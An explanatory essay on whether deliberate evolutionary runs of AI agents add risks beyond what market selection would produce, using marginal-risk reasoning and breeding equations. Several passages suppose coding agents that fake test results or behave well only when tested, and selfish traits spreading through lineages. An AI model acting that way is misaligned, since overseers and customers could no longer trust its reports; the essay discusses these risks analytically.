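# Laboratory evolution and market selection of AI systems: which risks does deliberate evolution add?

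## How AI systems are selected in laboratory runs and in markets

Engineers can deliberately evolve AI systems by having a computer make many altered copies of a program, score them, keep the best and repeat, with nobody choosing the individual changes. AI systems also undergo slower selection in the market, where customers adopt some and abandon others, and developers build the next version on what succeeded. Both processes resemble natural selection. Since 2023, some philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have debated whether these processes could favour selfish traits, which help a system spread or persist at human expense, whether or not the system intends anything.

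A narrower question is whether the deliberate runs create Darwinian risks of their own or only bring forward what market competition would produce anyway. Restricting the runs makes the world safer if they create new risks, but if markets would arrive at much the same systems a few years later, it mostly delays those systems.

### What selection needs

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Members of a population differ in their traits (variation), some leave more offspring because of those differences (differences in fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect fitness (heredity). These conditions don't require genes or life, so software can meet them.

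The conditions are easy to meet, and we can infer little from them about how dangerous a system is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that controlled breeding and blind evolution both meet them, though he considers the two fundamentally different. He writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the outcome depends on what the selection favours and who controls reproduction.

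A programmer has ten short programs that sort a list of names, and two of them are faster because they use a shortcut. The programmer deletes the other eight and makes five copies of each fast one, with a small edit in every copy. Fitness is the number of copies or successors a variant leaves, so the two fast programs each have a fitness of five and the rest have zero. One round of copying with changes, followed by selection, is a generation. A fast program and all the copies descended from it form a lineage, a line of systems in which each inherits something from an earlier one. These programs inherit code, but other AI systems can inherit training data, methods or weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

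The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from an equation that George Price published in 1972, which turns this bookkeeping into arithmetic. Give each program a value $z$ of 1 if it uses the shortcut and 0 if it does not, so that the average $\bar z$ is the share of programs with the shortcut. Write $f$ for a program's fitness and $\bar f$ for the average fitness. Over one generation the share changes by

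$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\, z\right) + \bar d$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference between copies and their parents, with each parent counted in proportion to the copies it leaves. In the example the covariance is 0.8, which takes the share from 20% to 100%. If the edits break the shortcut in one copy out of ten, $\bar d$ is −0.1 and the share ends at 90%.

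The equation has no term for anyone's intentions. If the two fast programs also happen to skip writing a log file, that trait has the same covariance with fitness as the shortcut, so it spreads just as quickly, although nobody scored the programs on it.

Biologists expect $\bar d$ to be negative for fitness itself, since most mutations are harmful. AI systems may differ. Harris points out that an AI that designs its own successor makes directed changes, and that the successor may have little in common with its parent after a single generation.

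### One generation of an evolutionary run

An evolutionary run is a deliberate laboratory process that repeats this cycle automatically. A well-known example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works and reports the results of trying it on 67 mathematical problems.

One example task is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming triangles or closed loops of four lines. A run could begin with a few simple programs that each build such a network. The system picks some of the better-scoring programs and passes their code, along with any advice the user has written, to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model then writes changed versions. It bases these "mutations" on the logic of the parent code, so they are far from random. An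 evaluator, which is an ordinary program that the user usually supplies, runs each new version and scores it by the number of lines minus a penalty for any forbidden shape. High-scoring programs become parents of the next generation.

Georgiev and colleagues mostly evolved programs that search for a good construction instead of writing one down directly. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and the evaluator scores it on whether it improves the best construction found so far. This may favor wide searches early in a run and fine adjustments later. The population's own progress therefore changes which variants succeed, even when a human wrote the evaluator.

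A laboratory run produces a tool. Google DeepMind's announcement of *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's mutations, so the system slightly sped up the training of the models it relies on. A scheduling rule can be wrong or brittle, but it cannot copy itself, and engineers can read its code.

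The winning program in a short evolutionary coding run typically has only a handful of ancestors, so the word "evolution" may suggest more history than the run contains. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) collected the full records of 121 runs from four such systems on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. Every run had 100 search iterations, and the collection holds 10,672 distinct programs, or about 88 per run, so each iteration adds roughly one program rather than replacing a whole population. The chain of parents from the best final program back to the starting one had a median length of six on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming tasks, though longer runs may have longer chains. Most of the budget went on branches that contributed nothing to the winner, and about 30% of the lines of code added during search exactly restored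 lines deleted earlier.

### Runs that evolve the agent itself

In AlphaEvolve, the program under selection is separate from the language model that rewrites it. Other runs combine the two in a population of AI agents, each a language model wrapped in code that gives it instructions, tools and a procedure for working through a task over many steps. The run copies and alters this surrounding code, and often the parent agent makes the changes.

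The Self-Improving Coding Agent of 2025 is a simple case. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system tests its agents on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, and makes the best one the editor. One sub-agent studies the archive of earlier versions and proposes an improvement, another writes it into the agent's own code, and a separate step verifies the result. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a more ambitious design, which extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier run for evolving coding agents. Selected parents produce modified versions of themselves, and can also change the procedure they use to make modifications. In the main experiments, the researchers did not let the agents change the rule for choosing parents, though an appendix reports preliminary attempts to let the system improve that rule too.

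These runs matter more for the question of risk than AlphaEvolve does because their agents write their own successors, whereas a sorting program or a scheduling rule does not control what its offspring look like. Whatever disposes an agent to write successors in one way can pass down the lineage. In Harris's model, humans set fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants receive, while the program itself determines which descendants it proposes. The agents are also general enough for a trait acquired in a run to show up elsewhere. An agent that has learned to produce misleading test results could plausibly mislead a customer, which is not a concern with a network of 50 points.

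Researchers use "evolving" more loosely than Lewontin's conditions allow. Live-SWE-Agent, one of the systems in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its own tools while it works on a software problem. A single agent that changes itself this way is learning or adapting. Selection requires several versions, some of which leave more successors than others.

### One round of market selection

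In market selection, competition affects which AI products are adopted, funded, copied and retired, and the process repeats with each new release. Suppose a firm releases a coding assistant. Some of the programmers who try it pay for it, and a few of those cancel their subscription to a rival product. The firm runs more copies to serve them and uses the revenue to buy computing power to train a successor. Where the terms of use permit, it also trains the successor on records of what users asked for and accepted. Rival firms study the product, read whatever its developers have published and imitate the features that sell. An assistant that attracts too few customers loses its funding, and its owner retires it.

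AlphaEvolve has been through part of this cycle as a product. DeepMind built it on an earlier system, FunSearch, keeping the central idea of searching among programs but extending it from functions of 10 to 20 lines to files of several hundred. Georgiev and colleagues report that, after its release, other groups brought out open-source systems for similar work, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, two of the four systems that Pelleriti and colleagues later studied. Google meanwhile offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers and then, according to Anant Nawalgaria, a product manager there, made it generally available in July 2026. AlphaEvolve therefore both runs laboratory selection and competes in a market, where its imitators have mainly copied its method.

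AI products in a market inherit traits in several ways. Inside a firm, developers may reuse an old model's code, training data and sometimes weights in a new one. Between firms, imitators mostly copy methods, and they choose which. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them exactly and train the model further. Users also pass things on. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists prompts, memories, tools and adapters (small add-on sets of weights) among the things that can persist from one version of an agent to the next. A product can therefore have many parents, including commercial failures, and its makers can leave out traits they dislike. Inheritance is much stricter in an agent run, where a child normally starts as a copy of its parent's code.

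Success is also harder to interpret in a market than in a laboratory run, where an evaluator scores each variant within minutes or hours. Market adoption depends on price, advertising and distribution as well as on the AI system's traits. If an assistant spreads because it came preinstalled on a popular phone, its spread is little evidence about its traits. Lewontin's second condition covers only differences in success that traits cause, so much of what happens in the AI market is not selection of AI systems.

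AI products reproduce in one sense, since serving more customers means running more copies. But selection may not require reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can undergo Darwinian evolution if some members persist longer than others, even when none reproduce. The paper is about the origin of life, so applying it to software is an analogy. If the argument holds, though, a shift of customers from one assistant to another counts as selection even before anyone builds a successor.

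### Breeders and ecosystems

Much of the current debate uses the terms "breeder scenario" and "ecosystem scenario", which come from Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. In an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they define "evolvable AI" as AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction in a breeder scenario, while in an ecosystem scenario selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

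The runs described so far are breeder scenarios, in which a person writes the evaluator and the system makes copies only as its operators have arranged. A standard illustration of the ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody scores the programs, and they become common by copying themselves efficiently or by exploiting their neighbours to get copied. As Boudry notes, Tierra is an ecosystem only on the inside, because its programs stay within a sealed environment that their operators can switch off.

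The term "breeder" describes who is in charge and does not imply safety. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding under human control can go wrong because breeders judge a complex system by its observable behaviour and may never see a rare catastrophic failure.

A market partly fits both descriptions. Each developer acts as a breeder of its own systems, since it decides what to build, tests the candidates and can delete the ones it dislikes. Once the products are on sale, however, their success depends on a very large number of purchases, investments and acts of imitation that no single party controls. A developer that disapproves of the result can change its own product but not the overall pattern. Even so, almost every successor exists because some person or firm decided to make it, which is not true of the programs in Tierra. Müller and colleagues consider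 a world of freely copied models with many selectors closer to ecology than to animal husbandry, while Boudry compares it to the breeding of dogs by thousands of unconnected owners.

How close the comparison is depends partly on how the model is released. A firm that serves a model only from its own computers can withdraw it. Once the weights are public, the firm can no longer control further copying, and selection depends on other people's preferences.

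*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) started the present debate with an argument about companies and militaries that compete by adopting the most effective agents. The argument does not depend on anyone running an evolutionary algorithm.

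## What marginal risk means and what it is measured against

Marginal risk is the expected harm with evolutionary runs minus the expected harm without them, while everything else continues. The world without runs is the baseline, and "expected" means that each possible harm is weighted by its probability. If competition alone favours selfish traits, as Hendrycks argues, some of the harm that follows an evolutionary run would have happened without it, and marginal risk excludes that share.

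Absolute risk is the total risk. Suppose coding agents that fake their test results will cost software firms $100 million over five years if nobody does evolutionary runs, and $103 million if some people do. The absolute risk is then $103 million, and the marginal risk of the runs is $3 million.

Marginal risk is often easier to estimate than total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is little evidence about the absolute probability of catastrophes, because they are rare and depend heavily on context. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. The true outcomes may arrive late or never, so it can be impossible to check how well either the process or the system performs, but the organisation can still compare the two.

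### The debate over open models

AI researchers developed the idea of marginal risk while debating whether developers should publish the weights of their models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces it to a policy brief that urged people to compare open models with closed ones or with older technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) then turned this advice into a six-step procedure. The analyst first names a threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The last two are to ask how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and to state the uncertainties and assumptions.

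The procedure gives different results for different threats. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers already had tools for this. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, since open models let non-experts make images that used to take some skill with Photoshop. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

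They also note that the framework does not weigh benefits against risks, misses dangers nobody has thought of, and does not get the relevant parties to coordinate. It has a further gap for evolutionary runs, because it covers deliberate misuse and sets AI takeover aside. A selfish trait can do harm without any malicious user, so there may be no attacker to describe in the framework's first step.

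Estimates of marginal risk also depend on when they are made. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing a new open model with existing tools, but warns that a comparison at release does not show how much harm will follow, because other people can later train the model further and weaken its protections. A lineage in an evolutionary run likewise keeps changing, so an estimate made at generation 10 may be useless by generation 500.

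### Three baselines

"Without evolutionary runs" doesn't specify what developers would do instead, and there are at least three possibilities.

In the first, markets continue without evolutionary runs. This baseline fits the question of whether runs only bring forward what competition would produce anyway.

In the second, developers who would have done an evolution run instead train a model for the same purpose with ordinary methods. Gradient training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps that reduce its errors, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Both can also produce proxy gaming, which is scoring well on a measure without achieving what it was meant to measure. Proxy gaming that would have appeared with or without evolution does not count as marginal risk.

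The third baseline holds capability fixed by assuming that an equally capable agent would arrive later by another route, perhaps because engineers design it by hand. The comparison then measures how the runs change risk by reaching that capability sooner and by a different process. It excludes dangers that come with the capability itself.

AI companies already use several baselines, sometimes within one document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines one threshold by whether a model could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, compared, for example, with a world that has only the best models of 2023. For automated AI research, the policy compares the pace of progress with the pace expected without significant help from AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently say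 which baseline they use. A model that gives useful advice on weapons adds a lot of risk relative to 2023 technology but perhaps almost none relative to a rival model that gives the same advice.

The market baseline can also change. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, accepted a competitive disadvantage, and later proposed capability limits for the whole industry. If limits like these slowed the market but did not apply to evolutionary runs, the marginal risk of the runs would rise even if the runs stayed the same.

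### Four things a run can change

A run can change when a harm arrives, how much of it there is, what kind it is, and how easily people notice and reverse it. Runs "merely concentrate" market risk if they change only the timing and amount of harm, and they create a "distinct" risk if they change the kind of harm or how easily people notice and reverse it.

Deliberate evolution could change the risk from agents that fake their test results in four ways. The timing changes if a run produces these agents, say, three years before the market would, and the amount changes if more firms end up using them. The kind of risk changes if an agent writes its own successors and passes on a trait that no pattern of customer demand would have favoured. Finally, customers could take much longer to find the problem if the agents come to behave well only when someone is testing them.

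Open models are a useful comparison for the fourth change. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers can't withdraw published weights or easily monitor what people do with them. So an open model and a closed model could differ in risk even if their abilities were identical.

A risk that deliberate evolution merely brings forward can still be large. Three extra years of a familiar harm may be much worse than a brief episode of a new one. Timing can also affect the amount of risk, because people may use the extra time to prepare. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) builds this into an economic model by assuming that a 12-month pause lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Because that drop is an assumption, the model is not evidence that a pause would work that well, but it does show how much can depend on an assumption about timing.

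### A toy calculation

This example uses invented numbers. A run breeds coding agents, and one lineage fakes its test results. Write the marginal risk as

$$M = p(T_m - T_r)h + U$$

where $p$ is the chance that the run's harmful trait reaches deployment, $T_m$ and $T_r$ are the months until the market and the run produce it, and $h$ is the harm it does per month. $U$ is the expected harm that markets alone would never cause.

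Let $p = 0.1$, $T_m = 36$, $T_r = 6$ and $h = 1$. The run produces the trait 30 months earlier, with a one in ten chance that it escapes, so the first term is 3, or three months' worth of harm. After month 36 the trait is present with or without the run, so the harm from then on cancels.

The marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. The table keeps the run fixed and replaces $T_m$ with a guess at when the same trait would come into use under each alternative.

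| Baseline | Month the trait arrives | First term |
|---|---|---|
| Markets continue without runs | 36 | 3.0 |
| Ordinary training instead | 9 | 0.3 |
| Same capability later, by another route | 24 | 1.8 |

If the alternative puts the trait into use before the run does, the first term should be zero, even though the formula makes it negative. A late run does not undo harm that has already begun. If the alternative would never produce the trait, the trait's harm belongs in $U$.

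Suppose $U = 1$, so that $M = 4$. Better screening cuts $p$ from 0.1 to 0.02, which lowers the first term to 0.6 and $M$ to 1.6. $U$'s share of the marginal risk rises from a quarter to more than 60%. This assumes that the screening catches only the kinds of traits testers already know about. If it also catches some unfamiliar ones, $U$ falls as well.

With $U = 20$, the original figures give $M = 23$, and 20 of that remains even if the market produces the faked results in the same month as the run. Whether markets would soon have got there anyway therefore makes little difference to the total. But $U$ is the hardest number to estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk without language models, which it estimates from historical rates, incident reports and expert judgment, and notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. $U$ has much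 the same problem, since the market has no record of harms it would never cause. Defenders of the "distinct" view in effect claim that $U$ is large enough to matter, so they need evidence from the runs themselves.

$M$ can also be negative. Suppose the run selects agents for reporting failed tests honestly, and these agents replace worse products that would otherwise have stayed on the market. $U$ must then be the harm that only the run causes minus the market harm that it prevents. If the run prevents 5 units of harm and causes no new kind of harm, $U = -5$ and $M = 3 - 5 = -2$. This reduction is real only if the agents are in fact more honest, and a run that rewards the appearance of honesty may not make them so.

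Like Kapoor and colleagues' framework, the formula leaves out benefits, so a run with a positive $M$ could still be worth doing if it finds something as useful as AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule.

### Does marginal reasoning excuse everyone?

The objection to measuring marginal risk is that nobody can observe the baseline, so anyone can pick one that makes their own contribution look small. The LessWrong forum essay *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If a second, equally careless laboratory opens, the first is no more justified in taking that risk.

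A reader's comment under the essay gives an extreme example of the excuse. In it, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, each such AI has only a 10% chance of being safe, and the first one built decides the outcome. The risk of catastrophe is 89.28%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, so each of the three can say that it adds only 2.88 percentage points. Those three shares add up to 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 points unaccounted for. The excuse works best when the total risk is intolerable, because the shares would come much closer to the total if the individual risks were small.

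Companies have put a version of this reasoning into policy. OpenAI's *updating our preparedness framework* allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Anthropic has dropped its commitment to bring its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

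Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably judge a competitor's model and safeguards, and they warn that many small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. Rising risk can also go unnoticed in the toy example. If the market produces the trait in month 12 instead of month 36, the first term falls from 3 to 0.6, and the run appears safer because the risk from the market has grown.

Reporting the absolute risk next to the marginal one deals with much of this. Over 60 months, with $U$ set to zero, the slower market causes 24 units of harm without the run and 27 with it. The faster market causes 48 without and 48.6 with. A reader who sees both totals can tell that the faster market is worse. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that assess both overall and marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Older industries judge the total against fixed limits. *Open Problems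 in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of British nuclear plants, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do instead of limits on the probability and severity of harm.

It also helps to count all evolutionary runs together and leave them all out of the baseline, so that a laboratory can't excuse its own run by pointing to the others. Marginal estimates still require guesses, but absolute estimates do too, and those guesses are usually harder. An analyst who is unsure whether the market would take 12 months or 60 can report that the first term lies between 0.6 and 5.4, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on that timing.

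Even so, people could still excuse the runs by pointing to the market, and the market by pointing to the runs. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would still hold them all liable. Likewise, if restricting only the runs would just delay the same harmful traits, the runs would still not be harmless, and the delay would be a reason to deal with market selection too.

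## How fast each kind of selection changes AI systems

In the toy calculation, much of the marginal risk came from how many months sooner a run would produce a harmful trait than the market would. That lead depends on how fast each kind of selection works, which depends on how long a generation takes, how much the variants differ, how strongly selection favours some of them, and how much of the winners' advantage their successors inherit. Plant and animal breeders calculate this speed with an equation that also applies to software, within limits.

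### The breeder's equation

The breeder's equation predicts how far the average of a trait moves in one generation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

$R$ is the response, the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. $S$ is the selection differential, the chosen parents' average minus the whole population's average before selection. The heritability $h^2$ is the fraction of the parents' advantage that passes to their offspring. Suppose a population of coding agents solves 40 of 100 test problems on average, and a run breeds from agents that average 60. Then $S$ is 20. If the successors average 50, $R$ is 10 and $h^2$ is 0.5.

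*Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* defines heritability as the genetic variance of a trait divided by the total variance that breeders measure. For AI agents, the counterpart of genetic variance is the variance in what copies inherit from their parents, such as code, prompts or weights. The rest of the variance is mostly luck. If an agent scored 60 because it drew easy problems, its copies do not inherit that advantage.

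To compare different traits, breeders measure $S$ in standard deviations. The standard deviation $\sigma_p$ says how widely the variants spread around their average, and in a bell curve about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of it. Dividing $S$ by $\sigma_p$ gives the selection intensity $i$. Covarrubias-Pazaran, Martini and colleagues (2021), in *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles*, also divide by the length of a breeding cycle, $t$, to get the response per unit of time:

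$$\frac{R}{t} = \frac{h^2\, i\, \sigma_p}{t}$$

They advise breeders of crops for small farmers on how to improve each term. Better field trials raise $h^2$ because they reduce the effect of luck. Testing more candidates or keeping fewer raises $i$. Breeders can shorten $t$ by taking parents from the first one or two rounds of yield trials instead of later ones, but they then need better data from those early rounds. AI developers have a similar choice, since a quick test allows more generations but also lets through more variants that scored well by luck.

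The response to selection grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. If the trait follows a bell curve, the selection intensity $i$ is 1.75 when the breeder keeps the top 10%, 2.67 for the top 1% and 3.96 for the best one in 10,000. Being a thousand times as selective therefore only slightly more than doubles the response. Halving the length of the cycle doubles the pace if nothing else changes.

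### The Price equation

The breeder's equation is a special case of the Price equation, which the ten sorting programs illustrated earlier:

$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\, z\right) + \bar d$$

As before, $z$ is the trait, $f$ is fitness, bars mark averages, and $\bar d$ is the average difference between successors and their parents. The left-hand side, $\Delta \bar z$, is $R$. The covariance, Cov, is positive when parents with high values of the trait tend to leave more successors.

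The covariance is the selection differential, $S$. It equals the average trait of the parents, counting each parent once per successor, minus the average trait of the whole population. In the sorting example, only the two programs with the shortcut left copies, so $S$ is 100% minus 20%, or 80 percentage points.

Now suppose that successors keep only a fraction $h^2$ of their parents' advantage and lose the rest. Then $\bar d = -(1-h^2)S$, and

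$$\Delta \bar z = S - (1-h^2)S = h^2 S$$

When the edits broke the shortcut in one copy out of ten, the share rose by 70 points instead of 80, so the heritability was seven eighths. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* lists the breeder's equation among several theorems that follow from Price's theorem in this way.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that Price's equation is an identity. It follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any population but predicts nothing. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner answers that a child learning the game needs to know exactly this, and that the equation likewise defines what selection is in any field. Researchers have applied it well beyond biology, for example to online communities in *Quantifying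 the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*.

The breeder's equation makes predictions from a value of $h^2$ assumed in advance. *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes* notes that the equation strictly applies only to selection within a single population, and a market in which several firms develop separate lineages doesn't quite meet that condition.

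The breeder's equation also leaves out design. An AI firm's engineers try to make each successor better than its parent, so $\bar d$ can be positive even after some of the parents' advantage is lost. If selection moves the average product by 0.1 standard deviations per generation and engineers add another 0.2, the equation covers only a third of the change. It therefore cannot forecast how fast AI products improve overall. It may be more useful for selfish traits, which engineers do not usually add on purpose.

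### A worked comparison

This illustration uses invented numbers for a run and a market that select on the same trait.

| | Run | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Keep the top 10% | Drop the bottom 20% |
| Selection intensity $i$ | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| Heritability $h^2$ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shift per generation, in standard deviations | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| Length of a generation | 1 day | 7 weeks |

Market selection goes through about 7.4 generations a year, which moves the trait by about 0.78 standard deviations. The laboratory run moves it further in a single generation.

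The run changes AI systems about 400 times as much per day as the market does. Its stronger selection contributes a factor of 5, its higher heritability a factor of 1.7, and its shorter generations a factor of 49. If the market selected as strongly as the run and its products inherited traits as reliably, the run would still be 49 times as fast.

The comparison may overstate how fast the run changes the trait relative to the market, because the two standard deviations may differ in size. The variants in a run often descend from one starting program, while products on the market come from firms with different methods and aims. If the agents in the run vary only a tenth as much as the products do, one generation of the run moves the trait by 0.088 market standard deviations, which is less than one generation of the market moves it.

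The calculation also overstates the speed of market selection because it assumes that products survive according to the trait alone, although price and advertising affect adoption too. If the correlation between the trait and adoption is 0.5, the selection differential halves and the market shifts the trait by only 0.39 standard deviations a year.

### When variation runs out

Both columns of the table assume that each generation is as varied as the last, which may be roughly true for short periods. But under this assumption, a year of daily generations would move the run's average by about 319 standard deviations, which is absurd for most traits. For example, a coding test with 100 problems has a maximum score, and once all agents reach it, their scores no longer vary.

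Suppose instead that copying adds no new variation. Each round of breeding from the top 10% then uses up some of the heritable differences. If the scores stay roughly bell-shaped, the response falls from 0.88 standard deviations in the first generation to 0.58 in the second, 0.42 in the third and 0.28 in the fifth. The total after five generations is about 2.5, compared with 4.4 if variation is constantly renewed. The sorting programs are an extreme case, because once all ten have the shortcut, the covariance is zero and selection can't spread it any further.

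Breeders manage genetic variation deliberately. Covarrubias-Pazaran and colleagues recommend breeding from only 20 to 30 elite parents and bringing in little outside material. Experiments and simulations suggest that this many parents carry enough variation for the short and medium term. Covarrubias-Pazaran and colleagues also advise monitoring diversity and using more families in a long programme than in a short one.

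In an evolutionary run, new variation has to come from the language model that writes the mutations. The model can produce changes endlessly, but many may not be new. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, for example, deleted lines of code kept coming back. A market gets new variation from research and new firms, and loses some when firms imitate one another.

### Generations in published runs

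The number of candidates in a run is a poor guide to the number of generations. Pelleriti and colleagues' runs had about 88 programs each, but the winner typically had four to six ancestors. If each step from parent to child counts as a generation, such a run had about five generations.

Those few generations can still pass quickly. The AlphaEvolve example has a time limit of 100 seconds per program, so scoring 100 programs one after another takes under three hours. Six generations in that time is one every half hour, plus the time the language model needs to write the programs. At the table's rate of 0.88 standard deviations per generation, six generations would shift a trait by 5.3 standard deviations. The market in the table would need almost seven years to match that.

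OpenAI recently ran a much wider search. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, report the company's announcement that roughly 10,000 agents, working at once and sharing promising results, reached a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in about 88 hours. The agents then spent 17 hours writing the argument in a form that a computer could check. Lo and Zhao compare this search to evolution because it keeps promising attempts and builds on them. But the breeder's equation suggests that widening a search with more agents adds much less than running it for more generations.

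### How often AI products change

Markets have no fixed generation time, so as a stand-in the table uses the median time a model leads the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmark results. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Epoch counted 17 changes of lead from February 2024 to mid-2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023 and that no model since has lasted much more than three months.

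A change of lead is a weak sign of market selection, because users don't all switch to whichever model has the highest score. Some changes are also very small. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.9 points every seven weeks. That is less than the width of the 90% uncertainty range for a single model, OpenAI's o1, which is 2.8 points. Claude Fable 5 took the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point in June 2026, according to ProPakistani. The old and new leaders can also come from the same developer, as when OpenAI's o3-pro overtook o3.

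Release dates give a similar figure. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4, which puts it in late April 2026.

Products stay in use for longer than that. By late October, about six months after GPT-5.5's release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* described GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 and no longer mentioned GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, also about six months after its release in August 2025 (OpenAI, 2026). If six months is the better estimate of a market generation, the market in the table moves 0.21 standard deviations a year instead of 0.78.

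Turnover is also uneven. Under OpenAI's *Deprecation notice*, outside developers who build models into their own software were to lose access to GPT-5.2-Codex in July 2026 but could use versions of the much older GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 until 23 October. Software that depends on an old model can keep it in use long after most ChatGPT users have moved on.

Users sometimes keep a model available too. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back because some paying users said they needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming. OpenAI later removed both models from ChatGPT on the same day.

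More often, the company decides when users change models. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* tells users that their existing conversations will continue on newer models. In *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, ShaggyBeats complained of getting a different model without warning. Such a replacement changes what millions of people use without customers choosing the new model over the old one. In the Price equation, a firm that replaces its own model with a redesigned one adds to $\bar d$, not to the covariance. Models can therefore turn over quickly even when selection by users is weak.

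### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed adaptation

The breeder's equation assumes that someone ranks the variants and picks the best. In their November 2026 draft, Lo and Zhao, two finance researchers at MIT, instead compare how quickly a population recovers after its environment changes if it relies on selection alone, if its members also learn, and if they also search for improvements.

Each member of the population chooses one of two actions, and only one of them succeeds in each generation. Members who chose it each leave the same number of offspring, and the others leave none. If all members of a lineage always chose the same action, the lineage would die out the first time that action failed. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action equals the probability that the action succeeds.

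Let $p$ be the probability that the first action succeeds and $f$ the share of a lineage that chooses it (so $f$ is no longer the number of successors). The growth that the lineage loses by choosing badly, which Lo and Zhao call its growth regret, is

$$\mathcal{R}_p(f) = p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

The regret is zero when $f = p$. For a population of two lineages, $f$ is the average over all its members. In the simulations, $p$ changes from 0.4 to 0.6 when only one member in 10,000 already has the right behaviour and the rest still behave as if $p$ were 0.4. A lineage that keeps the old behaviour has a regret of 0.081, so it grows about 7.8% less per generation than it could.

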